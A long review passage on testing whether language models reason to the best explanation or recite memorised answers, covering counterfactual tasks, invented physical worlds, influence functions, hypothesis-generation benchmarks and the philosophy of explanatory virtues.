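Even a well-built test item loses its value once a model has trained on it. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) therefore changed a rule in each of eleven familiar tasks so that memorized answers would be wrong. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine, where one carries at nine instead of ten. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, added two-digit numbers perfectly in base ten but got 23.4% right in base nine. When it reasoned step by step, it scored 98.2% in base ten and 38.6% in base nine.

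A model could fail such a test because it misunderstood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore included an easier question about each changed rule. For base nine, they asked which number comes after a given one, and GPT-4 was right 90% of the time. In chess, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether a sequence of opening moves was legal. GPT-4's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It could still say correctly where the pieces now stood.

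These results don't show that GPT-4 was only reciting. It did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, and with sixteen worked examples it reached 88.4% accuracy at base-nine addition. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist. Familiarity still had a strong effect, since all the models added better in bases eight and sixteen, which are common in computing, than in bases nine and eleven. Some of the changed tasks may also have been harder in themselves, and the experiment included no people for comparison.

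In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) found similar failures in newer models. They collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the originals correctly but only 50.7% of the altered versions. The 100 human participants answered 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions correctly.

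Fascendini and colleagues also tested for recall directly by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The more completely the models had memorised a riddle, the more likely they were to solve it, and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is what one would expect if they were recalling the stored answer instead of examining the question. But the models differed a good deal, and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly took most of the altered riddles literally. None of the models used extended reasoning before answering, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these mistakes a chain of thought would have prevented.

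Models seem to rely more on recall when questions are harder. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) describes tests in which models answered questions from databases containing altered facts. GPT-5.4-Mini read single cells just as accurately when their values were false. But false values lowered its accuracy by about 10 points when it had to combine tables, and by about 19 points on questions that required longer reasoning. A model that can repeat an altered fact may therefore still reason from the familiar one. In a test of abduction, showing that a model noticed a clue is not enough to show that the clue affected its explanation.

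The opposite design keeps the rules and changes the story. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) presents logic puzzles about who knows what, some in their famous textbook versions and others as new stories with the same structure. If a model solves only the famous versions, its success must depend partly on the familiar story.

### Invented worlds

Changing a rule leaves most of a task as it was. Researchers have gone further by inventing facts that no training document could contain. They have made up categories of things, altered formal systems and, most elaborately, invented laws of nature.

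Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, began with 118 problems from published research. They first measured how many of the published formulas the models could recall, by naming the variables and asking for the formula without providing data. All fourteen models could reproduce the same 11 formulas, and no model could reproduce any of another 46. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced the most, 44.1%.

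For each problem, they then created a new law by modifying a published formula. One new law adds a term to a formula for earthquake shaking to account for the energy that the waves lose as they travel. The models had to find the new law by choosing inputs and observing what a simulator returned. A model earned 50 points for the published formula alone, 75 if it also found most of the new terms, and 100 for the complete law. Submitting the published formula every time would therefore have earned an average of 50. GPT-6 averaged 72.5, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 58.7, and ten of the other twelve models averaged between 33 and 51. GPT-6's average is hard to explain by recall, because a model had to find new terms to score above 50 on a problem.

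In a related task, the models looked for formulas to fit real scientific data. Huang and colleagues found that weaker models often came up with formulas as good as the leading models' but then submitted worse ones. This reverses the DDXPlus result, in which choosing was the easier part. One difference is that the DDXPlus models chose from a list they were given, while these models had to judge their own candidates.

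Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, gave models even less help. They placed twelve models in a simulated room with balls and boxes, where in most cases one law of physics differed from the real one. Nobody told the models that anything was unusual or that they should look for a law. A report counted as a discovery only if it stated the law correctly and supported it with experiments. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of its runs and the other eleven models never did. When the experimenters told GPT-6 Astra to look for an altered law and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%.

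One of GPT-6 Astra's successes closely resembles inference to the best explanation. A red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were swapping colours, or each collision was flipping each ball to the other colour. To test this, the model collided two red balls, which would stay red under swapping but turn blue under flipping. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping. No physics textbook contains a colour-swapping law, so the model could not have recalled it.

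The low success rates are harder to interpret, because a run could fail for reasons other than poor abduction. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for instance, used an average of only 11 of its 100 turns. In one run, it saw a ball start moving unexpectedly but continued with the experiments it had already planned. Claude Opus 5 identified the right law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports had adequate experimental support. GPT-6 Astra made a full discovery in the same percentage of its runs. In rooms with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36.1% of reports across all models for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations.

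An invented world can also be too similar to the real one. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticises earlier tests in which the models received a standard law with different numbers and knew in advance which variables mattered. If a test changes the exponent in the law of gravity, the law a model has stored becomes wrong, but the model can keep its general form and fit the new number. This template filling would leave the hard part of the discovery untested. The worlds in *DiscoverPhysics* therefore have unusual force laws, and the model has to place test particles and watch how they move.

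Newly written computer programs serve the same purpose on a smaller scale. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to whatever the user enters, and returns 8 when the user enters 3. To say what it would have returned for 4, one must first infer that the hidden number is 5, unless that number is given. According to *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), reasoning models of that year, such as o4-mini, were nearly perfect on programming questions when the hidden part was given, but got fewer than half right when they had to infer it first. This is a narrow form of abduction, because the code itself limits what the hidden part could be. But the two versions use similar programs, so difficulty in reading code can't account for the gap.

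### Tracing an answer to its training documents

All of these methods keep stored answers out of the test. Researchers with access to the training data can instead look for the documents that affected a particular answer. The most direct way would be to delete a document, train the model again and see what changed, but repeating this for millions of documents would be hopelessly expensive. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used an approximation called an influence function:

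influence of document x ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and L(x, θ) measures how badly the model predicts document x. The gradient ∇L(x, θ) describes how that error changes with the weights. H describes how the error over the whole training set curves around the current weights, and −H⁻¹∇L(x, θ) estimates how the weights would shift if the document counted slightly more in training. The function f is the log-probability of the model's answer, and multiplying the weight shift by the gradient of f gives the estimated change in that log-probability. A document with a large positive influence made the answer more likely.

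Ruis and colleagues applied this to two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and a sample of 5 million documents from their training data. They compared factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, with simple mathematical ones, such as the slope of a line through two points. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The sample did include documents containing answers to some steps in the mathematical problems, but those documents had little influence.

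The documents that influenced the models' answers to mathematics questions often demonstrated a method. For the larger model, the 100 most influential documents for each of the twenty slope questions included code or equations for finding a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. The models seem to have learned a procedure from many examples and applied it to new cases.

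This is strong evidence against recall of the answers, with some limits. The sample contained only a small part of the training data, so the crucial documents might have been elsewhere. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant. They also left out the later fine-tuning. For abduction, the main limit is that a learned procedure can itself be a template. A model can put two new points into the formula for a slope without recalling a stored answer or forming an explanation. A similar study of diagnoses would need to check whether the influential documents described the same illness or showed how to compare one illness with another.

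### New mathematical proofs

Recent proofs in mathematics provide a simpler argument against stored answers. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem about how well computers can approximate the solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, saw a completely new construction in the proof. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Nobody had found these proofs before, so the models could not have reproduced them from training documents.

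A proof is a deduction, and a proof checker can confirm every step, whereas the best explanation of a wet lawn might still be false. The search for a proof may well involve something like abduction, such as guessing that a certain construction would account for a pattern in simpler cases. But the finished proof doesn't show whether the model worked that way or tried many possibilities until one passed the checker.

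## Producing hypotheses, and the true one that was never considered

Someone who accepts an explanation because it is better than the alternatives has compared it only with the ones they thought of, and the true explanation may not have been among those they considered. A proof checker, by contrast, can accept a proof without looking at any other proof.

### The best of a bad lot

In 1989, as Dellsén reports, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that inference to the best explanation chooses only among hypotheses that people have already put forward, so "our selection may well be the best of a bad lot". Even if scientists were excellent judges of explanations, and better explanations really were more likely to be true, the rule would still lead them to a false conclusion whenever all their hypotheses were false.

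According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the textbook version of abduction has a comparative premise but an absolute conclusion. It goes from the premise that one candidate explanation is better than the others on a list to the conclusion that this candidate is true. This step also requires assuming that the best of all possible explanations is usually on the list. Van Fraassen found it implausible that people are good enough at thinking of explanations for that to be so.

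Suppose someone finds the lawn wet and thinks of two explanations, a sprinkler and dew. They judge that, if it was one of the two, the probability that it was the sprinkler is 0.9. But they also give a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that it was neither, which philosophers call the catch-all. The probability of the sprinkler is then

0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36.

The sprinkler is a much more likely cause than dew, but it probably didn't wet the lawn. Ruling out dew would raise the sprinkler's probability only to 0.36 / 0.96, or 0.375, because evidence against dew need not be evidence against rain or a burst pipe. The catch-all's probability would have to fall below about 0.44 for the sprinkler to be more likely than not, assuming the sprinkler keeps its 0.9 share of the rest.

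The mere possibility of a bad lot is a weak objection, because any reasoning short of deduction can go wrong. In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford strengthened the objection with cases from the history of science. In the nineteenth century, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a different theory of heredity, and all three were false. The chromosome theory of Boveri and Sutton arguably explains heredity better than any of them, but nobody formulated it until the early twentieth century. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and argues from such cases that today's scientists are probably missing better theories too. The argument is much weaker when a mechanic diagnoses a car that won't start, because mechanics have already seen nearly every possible cause.

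### The replies and what they cost

Peter Lipton replied in 1993 that if van Fraassen grants that scientists are good at ranking explanations, he can't doubt that they are good at producing them. To rank explanations well, scientists need background theories that are mostly true. They got those theories from earlier inferences to the best explanation, so the true theory must usually have been among the explanations they considered. Dellsén answers that a ranking can be good relative to the background theories even if those theories are false. In the early twentieth century, geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift partly because the geophysics of the time implied that continents couldn't move as fast as his theory required. They ranked the theories correctly given what they believed, and reversed the ranking in the late 1950s after the geophysics had changed.

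Lipton's argument is even weaker for a language model. Lipton assumes that whoever ranks the explanations belongs to the tradition that came up with the background theories. A model takes its background theories from text, after other people have come up with them, so it might rank explanations well but be poor at producing them.

Another reply, along lines that Lipton also proposed, is to add the catch-all to the list as one more candidate. If the candidates are H₁ to Hₙ, the new one is "not H₁ and not H₂ … and not Hₙ". One item on the list must now be true. But the new candidate has hardly any content, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. "Neither the sprinkler nor dew" doesn't imply anything about whether the street is wet, so it will come last as an explanation, if anyone can rank it at all. Assigning it a probability is also hard, because nobody knows how well an unformulated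 hypothesis would fit the evidence, and the 0.6 in the lawn example was a guess.

Lipton requires that the best explanation also be good enough, a condition Alan Musgrave had proposed in a similar form. This blocks some bad inferences, but philosophers have not agreed on what counts as good enough. Dellsén adds that scientists who accepted a theory and later abandoned it for a better one must have thought the first was good enough at the time. A threshold that lets in the theories scientists have sensibly accepted will therefore also let in many false ones.

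Theo Kuipers weakened the conclusion instead. On his version, if one hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rivals, we may infer only that it is closer to the truth than they are. The premise and conclusion are then both comparative, so the objection no longer applies. Dellsén once defended a similar rule, on which we may infer only that the best explanation is more likely to be true than its rivals, and argued that this is usually enough to adopt it as a working hypothesis. But sometimes people need more than a comparison. Governments cut emissions because they think the theory of human-caused warming is true, or close to it, and not merely better than its current competitors.

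Jonah Schupbach argued in 2014 that the objection is misguided because it attributes a fault in the inputs to the form of inference. Deduction also yields false conclusions from false premises, and nobody counts that against deduction. His argument may successfully defend the rule, but it doesn't help someone looking at the wet lawn decide whether to believe the sprinkler caused it.

Dellsén argued in 2017 that the best-known defences of the unrevised rule don't answer van Fraassen's objection. His own revision, explanatory consolidation, makes the inference a long process. Scientists accept the best explanation tentatively and then accumulate two kinds of information. As evidence for the hypothesis builds up, it becomes less plausible that some rival could explain all of it equally well. And when people repeatedly try and fail to think of a better explanation, it becomes more plausible that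 there isn't one. A single answer from a person or a model can't be the product of such a process unless others have already done the consolidating. A failed search is also weak evidence that no better explanation exists if the searchers were unlikely to find one anyway.

### Leaving out the right answer

Van Fraassen's objection suggests a simple experiment. A tester who knows that it rained in the night can leave rain off the list of options, without changing the evidence, and see what happens to the model's confidence in the others. Here is how a consistent reasoner would respond:

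| Explanation | Rain on the list | Rain left off |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.50 | (not offered) |
| Sprinkler | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Dew | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Removing rain from the list moves its probability to "something else" and does not make the sprinkler more likely. A reasoner who forgot about rain would wrongly divide its probability among the remaining options.

The experiment is easy to misread if the list has no "something else" option. Researchers often measure a model's confidence by scaling the probabilities it gives the listed answers so that they add up to one. In the example, the sprinkler would get 0.36 / 0.40, or 0.9, even though the reasoner thinks that answer is probably wrong. The 0.9 is only the sprinkler's share among the listed answers, so a high value after the right answer has been removed is not in itself a sign of overconfidence.

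*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) used a measure of this kind to test six models on questions about videos. Removing the right answer barely changed the models' confidence in the option they picked. That alone is weak evidence, for the reason just given. But when the list included "none of the above", the models gave it almost no probability and strongly preferred a wrong answer. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), which used a small OpenAI model, making "none of the above" the right answer lowered the average probability of the chosen option by only 0.03.

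Systems are better at rejecting a list that lacks the true answer when the options are obviously wrong. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports on decision models, which are built to pick from a list and attach probabilities. These models chose "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time when all the options came at random from other questions. The figure was 79% to 88% when the options were the plausible wrong answers to a question from HotpotQA, a test that draws on several documents, and 7% to 37% on lists about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Van Fraassen's worry was about lists like these last ones, since scientists choose among plausible theories.

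A model might also pick a wrong option because it assumes the right answer is listed, which is usually sensible since exams nearly always include it. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) addresses this by telling models that there may be no valid option and that they lose a point for choosing an invalid one. The rate at which models declined to choose still differed from their accuracy on the original questions by 2.4 to 30.3 percentage points. Some models picked a wrong option even on questions they had repeatedly answered correctly when the right answer was listed.

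That last result is a little surprising, because a model that has the answer stored can reject the list without abduction, by checking whether that answer is on it. Missing knowledge can't explain the failure on those questions, so the list itself must have made the models more likely to choose from it. Since familiar questions can be handled from memory, success on them would not show that a model can recognise a bad lot. Testing that requires a question to which the model has no stored answer, so that the only sign of a missing option is that every listed option fits the evidence poorly.

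The wording of the extra option also matters. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) describes a medical test in which the right answer was replaced with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The test recorded both the model's stated confidence and the probability it gave to its choice, which is useful because stated confidences need not add up to one across the options. The replacement option doesn't fit every case, however. A patient's symptoms might be enough to identify an illness that isn't on the list, and a doctor would then say "none of these" rather than "I can't tell". Asking a model only whether it is in a test or in ordinary use creates a similar difficulty, because the question leaves out all the other possibilities.

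### Finding explanations without a list

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 27 sets of problems. For two of the sets, ART and e-CARE, it had the models both choose an explanation from a list and write their own. The models averaged 84.5% on ART and 82.8% on e-CARE when choosing, but 38.2% and 47.5% when writing.

Part of this drop comes from the scoring. The original versions of both tests offer two options, so guessing gets half the answers right, while guessing at an explanation from scratch gets almost none right. Another language model also marked each written explanation by comparing it with a single reference answer, so it may have rejected good explanations that differed from it. Still, choosing an explanation clearly requires less than producing one. Salimi and colleagues also tested Jev, a decision model that writes no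 explanations, and it scored 86.7% on ART and 88.0% on e-CARE.

In the chains of thought, the right explanation stayed under consideration more when the final answer was correct (an average score of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when it was not (0.16). This is partly true by definition, since a model that ends with the right answer must have mentioned it at some point. Failed chains of thought were also slightly more varied than successful ones (0.70 against 0.59), so mentioning many ideas did not guarantee mentioning the right one.

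### Counting explanations that fit

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEAR*, avoid the problem of the single reference answer by not using one. In their puzzles, each hypothesis is a short computer program that turns inputs into outputs, so a computer can check it. The model proposes a program that fits a few observations, then keeps proposing others that also fit but differ from the earlier ones. It stops after three bad attempts. An attempt is bad if the program doesn't run, contradicts an observation, or repeats at least 80% of the predictions already made.

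GEAR scores the resulting set of hypotheses in three ways. Consistency is whether a hypothesis gives the right output for every observation. Generalisability is the share of a large set of other inputs for which the hypothesis makes any prediction. Diversity is how much the hypotheses disagree about those inputs, and He and colleagues measure it by the average number of different predictions per input (γ) and the average dissimilarity between pairs of hypotheses (β, from 0 to 1).

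One of the paper's examples has three observations: 1 gives 1, 10 gives 1, and 100 gives 1. A table that lists only these pairs is consistent but predicts nothing else, so it is the counterpart of pure recall. "Reverse the digits" and "always answer 1" also fit, and both make predictions for new inputs. For 5, 12 and 20, reversing gives 5, 21 and 2, while the other rule gives 1 each time. The two hypotheses disagree on all three, so γ is 2 and β is 1. Suppose the model now adds "divide the number by itself", which is worded differently but also gives 1 for all three inputs. Rewording a hypothesis this way doesn't raise the model's score, because γ stays at 2 and β falls to 2/3.

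He and colleagues gave nine models 1,500 problems, each with one to four observations. The models, which included OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini, are old by late-2026 standards. They produced 50,340 hypotheses. Only 17,835 (35%) were consistent with the observations, while 28,159 contradicted an observation in the prompt and the rest were not usable programs. The two OpenAI reasoning models produced the most consistent hypotheses. Among the open-weight models, size made little difference to diversity, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, did worse on β than models with 7 and 9 billion.

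He and colleagues then checked the consistent hypotheses against up to four observations that the models had not seen. Many failed, but those that passed still made different predictions. On puzzles about which objects switch a light on, the hypotheses that passed four extra checks gave about 1.5 different predictions per input. He and colleagues estimate that marking against a single reference answer rejects around 80% of the hypotheses that are just as plausible on the evidence given. That makes it hard to know how much of the drop on ART and e-CARE reflects bad explanations.

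GEAR has the opposite weakness, because a hypothesis can fit the observations without explaining them. "Reverse the digits, except on numbers above 500, where the answer is 7" fits the three observations and would add to a model's diversity score. The scores don't penalise it for being arbitrary, because He and colleagues deliberately leave out the criteria people use to rank explanations. A good score is therefore evidence only that a model can produce candidate hypotheses, which is abduction in Peirce's sense.

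They also trained three small models to prefer hypotheses that score well. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of new problems for which at least one of three hypotheses was right rose from 0.4% to 6.5%. A good part of that gain probably came from learning the format rather than from better abduction, because the model wrote a usable program only 15% of the time before training and 97% of the time afterwards.

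### How many explanations a model misses

GEAR can count the explanations a model finds but not those it misses, because nobody has a complete list. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses problems small enough for a computer to list every hypothesis that fits. In one kind, the model is told which parts of a system change when each part is disturbed, and it proposes causal diagrams that would produce those results. In another, it is given the top view of a stack of blocks and proposes three-dimensional arrangements. In the third, it proposes logical rules that link the traits of two parents to those of their offspring. The model is usually asked for as many hypotheses as there are correct ones, so a perfect model could find them all.

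On the easier diagrams and blocks, GPT-5 found nearly all the correct answers. On a larger problem with 160 correct diagrams, every diagram it proposed fitted the evidence, but it repeated itself so much that it found only 71.2% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 72.4% and Grok-4 57.7%, also with no wrong proposals. All three models would have received full marks on an ordinary test, which checks only whether the proposals fit the evidence. The logical rules were harder. On the most difficult set, GPT-5 found 48.0%, and no other model did better.

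Asking for more hypotheses was not a reliable cure. When Chen and colleagues tripled the number of attempts on the hardest rules, Claude Opus 4 found 1.8 percentage points more, GPT-4o found 1.4 points fewer and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9.9 points fewer. They explain the general difficulty with a formula. If a model proposes a particular hypothesis with probability p each time, and its attempts are independent, the chance that it proposes it at least once in N attempts is

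1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If a model has a 0.001 chance of producing a particular hypothesis on each independent attempt, it has about a 15% chance of producing it at least once in 160 attempts, and it needs nearly 700 attempts to reach an even chance. A model that puts most of its probability on a few hypotheses will therefore keep returning to them, even if it could in principle produce all the others.

These figures also bear on Dellsén's proposal that failed searches for alternatives should raise confidence in a hypothesis. Suppose there are 100 cases like the wet lawn, and the true explanation is missing from the list in 60 of them. A search that finds a missing explanation 70% of the time, roughly GPT-5's rate on the larger diagram problem, will find it in 42 of those cases and miss it in 18. If the search never turns up a false lead, it will also find nothing in the 40 cases where the truth was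 already on the list. The truth is therefore still missing in 18 of the 58 failed searches, or 31%, and a failed search raises the sprinkler's overall probability from 0.36 to about 0.62. If the search succeeds only 15% of the time, the truth is still missing in 51 of 91 failed searches, or 56%, and the sprinkler's probability rises to just 0.40. So when a model writes "no other explanation comes to mind", that is useful evidence only if the model tends to find other explanations when they exist.

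A poor first list of hypotheses also limits the model's later answers if the model never revises it. In one AbductionBench task, eight models received evidence about a cyberattack in four to six instalments and named the likely attacker after each. In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model named the same attacker every time. Only seven runs began with a wrong answer and ended with the right one.

### Knowing that something is wrong but not what

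People often realize that all their hypotheses are wrong before they think of a better one. A mechanic may be certain that the battery, the fuel and the starter are fine and still have no idea why the car won't start. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) uses a test called Elenchos to separate rejecting the existing hypotheses from finding a better one.

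The test starts from a formal system such as the lambda calculus, a minimal language that computes by applying functions to expressions and rewriting the result by fixed rules. The model receives the standard system and a second version that may have one or more altered rules. It has to decide whether the two differ and, if so, which rule changes would explain the differences in behaviour.

A pocket calculator gives a simpler example of the same task. One that follows the usual order of operations returns 14 for 2 + 3 × 4. If another returns 20, anyone who can do the sum will notice that something has changed. But the calculator might be working from left to right or doing additions before multiplications, since both give 20. Entering 2 × 3 + 4 would distinguish the two rules, because the first gives 10 and the second gives 14.

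Steiglechner and colleagues found that models often recognised that a system had changed but struggled to identify which change was responsible. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some of them. Letting the models reason longer before answering helped only modestly, though the researchers describe this finding as preliminary. In Peirce's terms, the models noticed the surprising fact but couldn't supply the hypothesis that would make it a matter of course.

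As with the invented laws of physics, recall is unlikely to account for correct answers about unusual changes. Detecting a change requires much less than identifying it, because a model that has learned the standard system well only has to recognize that an output is wrong. Success at detection is therefore poor evidence of abduction, but it is still useful. An answer that the rules have changed in some unknown way in effect puts the model's probability on the catch-all, which models rarely did in the multiple-choice tests. Unlike those tests, Elenchos explicitly asks whether anything has changed.

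### Training text and education

People, like language models, can be limited to explanations that their training has made familiar. Stanford's examples are all of people. Darwin, Galton and Weismann were trained in the biology of their time, and all three missed the same theory. If this limit showed that a language model was retrieving and not reasoning, it would show the same of them.

Training doesn't restrict a model absolutely either. In principle, a model gives some probability to every possible next token, so it could produce any hypothesis that can be written down, though the chance can be too small to matter. On a set of logical rules, Chen and colleagues found that all seven of their models missed every correct hypothesis with more than three logical operations, although GPT-5 found 61.2% of the simpler ones. When told how complex each hypothesis should be, Grok-4 found 17.2% of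 the complex ones, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 3.3 found 3.4% each, and the other three models still found none. So Grok-4, at least, could form some complex hypotheses that it didn't offer without that instruction. With it, GPT-5 found fewer hypotheses overall, because it used attempts on complex rules that it could have used on simple ones.

Newer models have also come up with hypotheses they could not have read. GPT-6 Astra did this with the colour-swapping law in Yang and colleagues' simulated room, just after watching two balls collide. People also often think of new hypotheses after making new observations. Biologists, for example, arrived at the chromosome theory after they had begun to watch chromosomes through microscopes. A model can get this kind of help if it can run experiments, but not if it only answers questions.

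The clearest disadvantage of models is that they are so alike. Scientists in the same field have had different teachers and hobbies and have read different books, so one of them may think of something that never occurred to the others. A thousand copies of a model have had exactly the same training and differ only in their prompts and in the random selection of tokens. Chen and colleagues found that this random selection mostly produces the same few answers. Using several different models should help, though developers train them on much of the same text.

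GEAR and HypoSpace compare models only with each other, so we don't yet know whether training text narrows a model's candidates more than education narrows a person's. Researchers could extend HypoSpace to find out by giving a hundred people the same diagram problem, with as many attempts each as the model gets, and comparing the average person's coverage with the average run's. They could then pool the hundred people's lists and compare them with the pooled lists from a hundred runs of the model. If a typical person found fewer diagrams than a typical run but the people together found far more than the runs together, the model would cover more than an individual does, but its runs would overlap more than people's lists do.

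## Comparing explanations by simplicity, scope and coherence

Once several explanations are on the list, a reasoner still has to decide which is best. Philosophers call the grounds for deciding, some of which Harman listed, explanatory virtues. The main ones are:

- Simplicity: the explanation makes few assumptions. Overnight rain is a simpler explanation of a wet lawn and a wet street than a sprinkler together with a burst pipe.
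- Scope: it accounts for a lot of the evidence. Rain accounts for wet roofs as well, and a sprinkler doesn't.
- Unification: it connects observations that had seemed unrelated. Rain connects the wet lawn with the cancellation of last night's outdoor concert.
- Coherence with background: it fits what we already have good reason to believe. Dew fits what we know about clear, cool nights, but a tidal wave is hard to believe in two hundred miles inland.
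- Freedom from ad hoc additions: it contains no assumption that someone added only to protect it from contrary evidence. If the street turns out to be dry, "it rained, and then somebody mopped the street" is ad hoc.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turn several of these into formulas. They measure unification, for instance, by how much more probable an explanation makes the observations together than they would be if each arose independently. They replace the ban on ad hoc additions with a requirement that the explanation be hard to vary. An explanation E meets it if no small edit would increase

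log P(evidence | E) − k(E),

where k(E) is a measure of E's complexity. Adding the mop improves the fit with a dry street, but the addition has its own cost in complexity.

Simplicity is the hardest of the virtues to pin down. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (2024) measures it by counting an explanation's requirements. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three other measures (the number of things the explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it) and warn that different measures may rank explanations differently. Psychologists have usually counted causes. In an example from *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Chris is exhausted and losing weight. Chronic fatigue syndrome would explain both symptoms with one cause, while insomnia and a poor appetite would explain them with two. A third explanation is that depression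 brought on the insomnia and the poor appetite. It has three causes, more than either of the others, but only the depression is left unexplained. If we count only unexplained causes, this explanation is as simple as chronic fatigue syndrome.

The virtues can also conflict. A prankster who hoses whatever the householder is about to inspect would account for every wet and dry patch in the street. This explanation has wide scope and is simple, since it needs only one culprit. But it fits badly with what we know about neighbours, and one could adjust it to suit any new evidence. Philosophers have no agreed rule for how much coherence to give up for a given gain in scope.

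### Whether the virtues indicate truth

People might prefer simple explanations only because they are easier to remember and use. Van Fraassen holds a similar view, that simplicity and related virtues give us reasons to use a theory but not to believe it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead define explanatory virtues as properties that reliably indicate truth, and use "explanatory values" for whatever scientists actually prize. Their definition leaves open whether simplicity is a virtue or only a value.

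*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) reviews some of the reasons given for thinking that simplicity indicates truth. Isaac Newton believed that nature is simple. Modern statisticians point out instead that a complicated hypothesis can fit chance patterns in the data, and will then predict new data badly.

In some cases logic guarantees that the simpler explanation is at least as probable. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* calls one explanation more modest than another if its requirements are a subset of the other's. For a wet street, rain is a more modest explanation than rain plus a burst pipe, and it is at least as probable because it rained in every case where both happened. Most comparisons lack this guarantee. A flash flood is one cause and a sprinkler followed by dew is two, but on most streets the sprinkler and dew are more likely.

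Wide scope seems to be a sign of truth only relative to particular rivals and to how common their causes are. "It rained all over the county" explains more than "it rained on this street", but it can't be more probable, because it implies that it rained on this street. Critics can therefore say that explanations with wide scope are riskier to believe. The natural reply, which seems right, is that these two claims aren't rivals. If lawns are wet all over the county, the rival to widespread rain is that thousands of sprinklers happened to run on the same night, which is far less likely than rain.

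### How people weigh simplicity against frequency

Lombrozo asked students to diagnose Treda, an alien with sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms. Two others cause one symptom each, and nothing else causes either. When asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96% of the students chose the single disease. This choice could be sensible. If each disease independently affects 50 of the planet's 750 aliens, the probability of having the single disease is 1/15, while the probability of having both of the others is only 1/225.

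Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how common each disease was. In the most extreme version, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the diseases that cause one each. Having both of those diseases was then ten times as likely as having the single disease (0.67 against 0.067), but 39% of the students still chose the single disease. Across all versions, the students' choices changed with the frequencies about as much as they should have, but they answered as if they had started out thinking the single disease was about four times as likely as the pair (a prior probability of about 79%).

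In another experiment, 108 students learned the frequencies by looking at groups of aliens who had tested positive or negative, and later estimated how common each disease was. When the pair was twice as likely as the single disease, about 7% of aliens had the single disease. Students who had chosen the pair estimated 8% on average, while those who had chosen the single disease estimated 19%. The overestimate appeared only where the simple explanation was improbable, so Lombrozo thinks that committing to that explanation distorted the students' estimates, rather than distorted estimates leading them to choose it.

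The preference for a single disease fell sharply when Lombrozo told the students how many aliens had both diseases. In a version where the pair was one and a half times as likely, 61% chose the single disease without that number, and 17% chose it with the number. When students were asked for the "most likely" explanation but not given the number, 46% still chose the single disease. Many students therefore seem to have used simplicity as a substitute for a probability they hadn't worked out, rather than just preferring neat explanations. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) mention some evidence that people also use simplicity to judge how probable the symptoms would be if an explanation were true.

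People don't always prefer the simpler explanation, however. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults in which this preference was strongest in problems like Treda's, where one or two causes explain two independent effects. It was modest when two causes had to act together to produce one effect, and in a third arrangement of causes people preferred the more complex explanation. Anyone who compares a model with people therefore has to give both the same kind of problem.

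### Simple explanations are often the familiar ones

Giving a language model such problems about ordinary illnesses would show little about whether it compares explanations. Lombrozo describes an experiment from 1993 in which Cheryl is tired, has gained weight and has an upset stomach. Pregnancy could explain all three symptoms, or she could have mononucleosis, have stopped exercising and have caught a virus. People preferred pregnancy, but Lombrozo points out that they may have thought it more probable. A language model could also choose pregnancy through a learned link, without comparing the two explanations, because a great deal of text mentions pregnancy alongside these symptoms and hardly any mentions the other three causes together.

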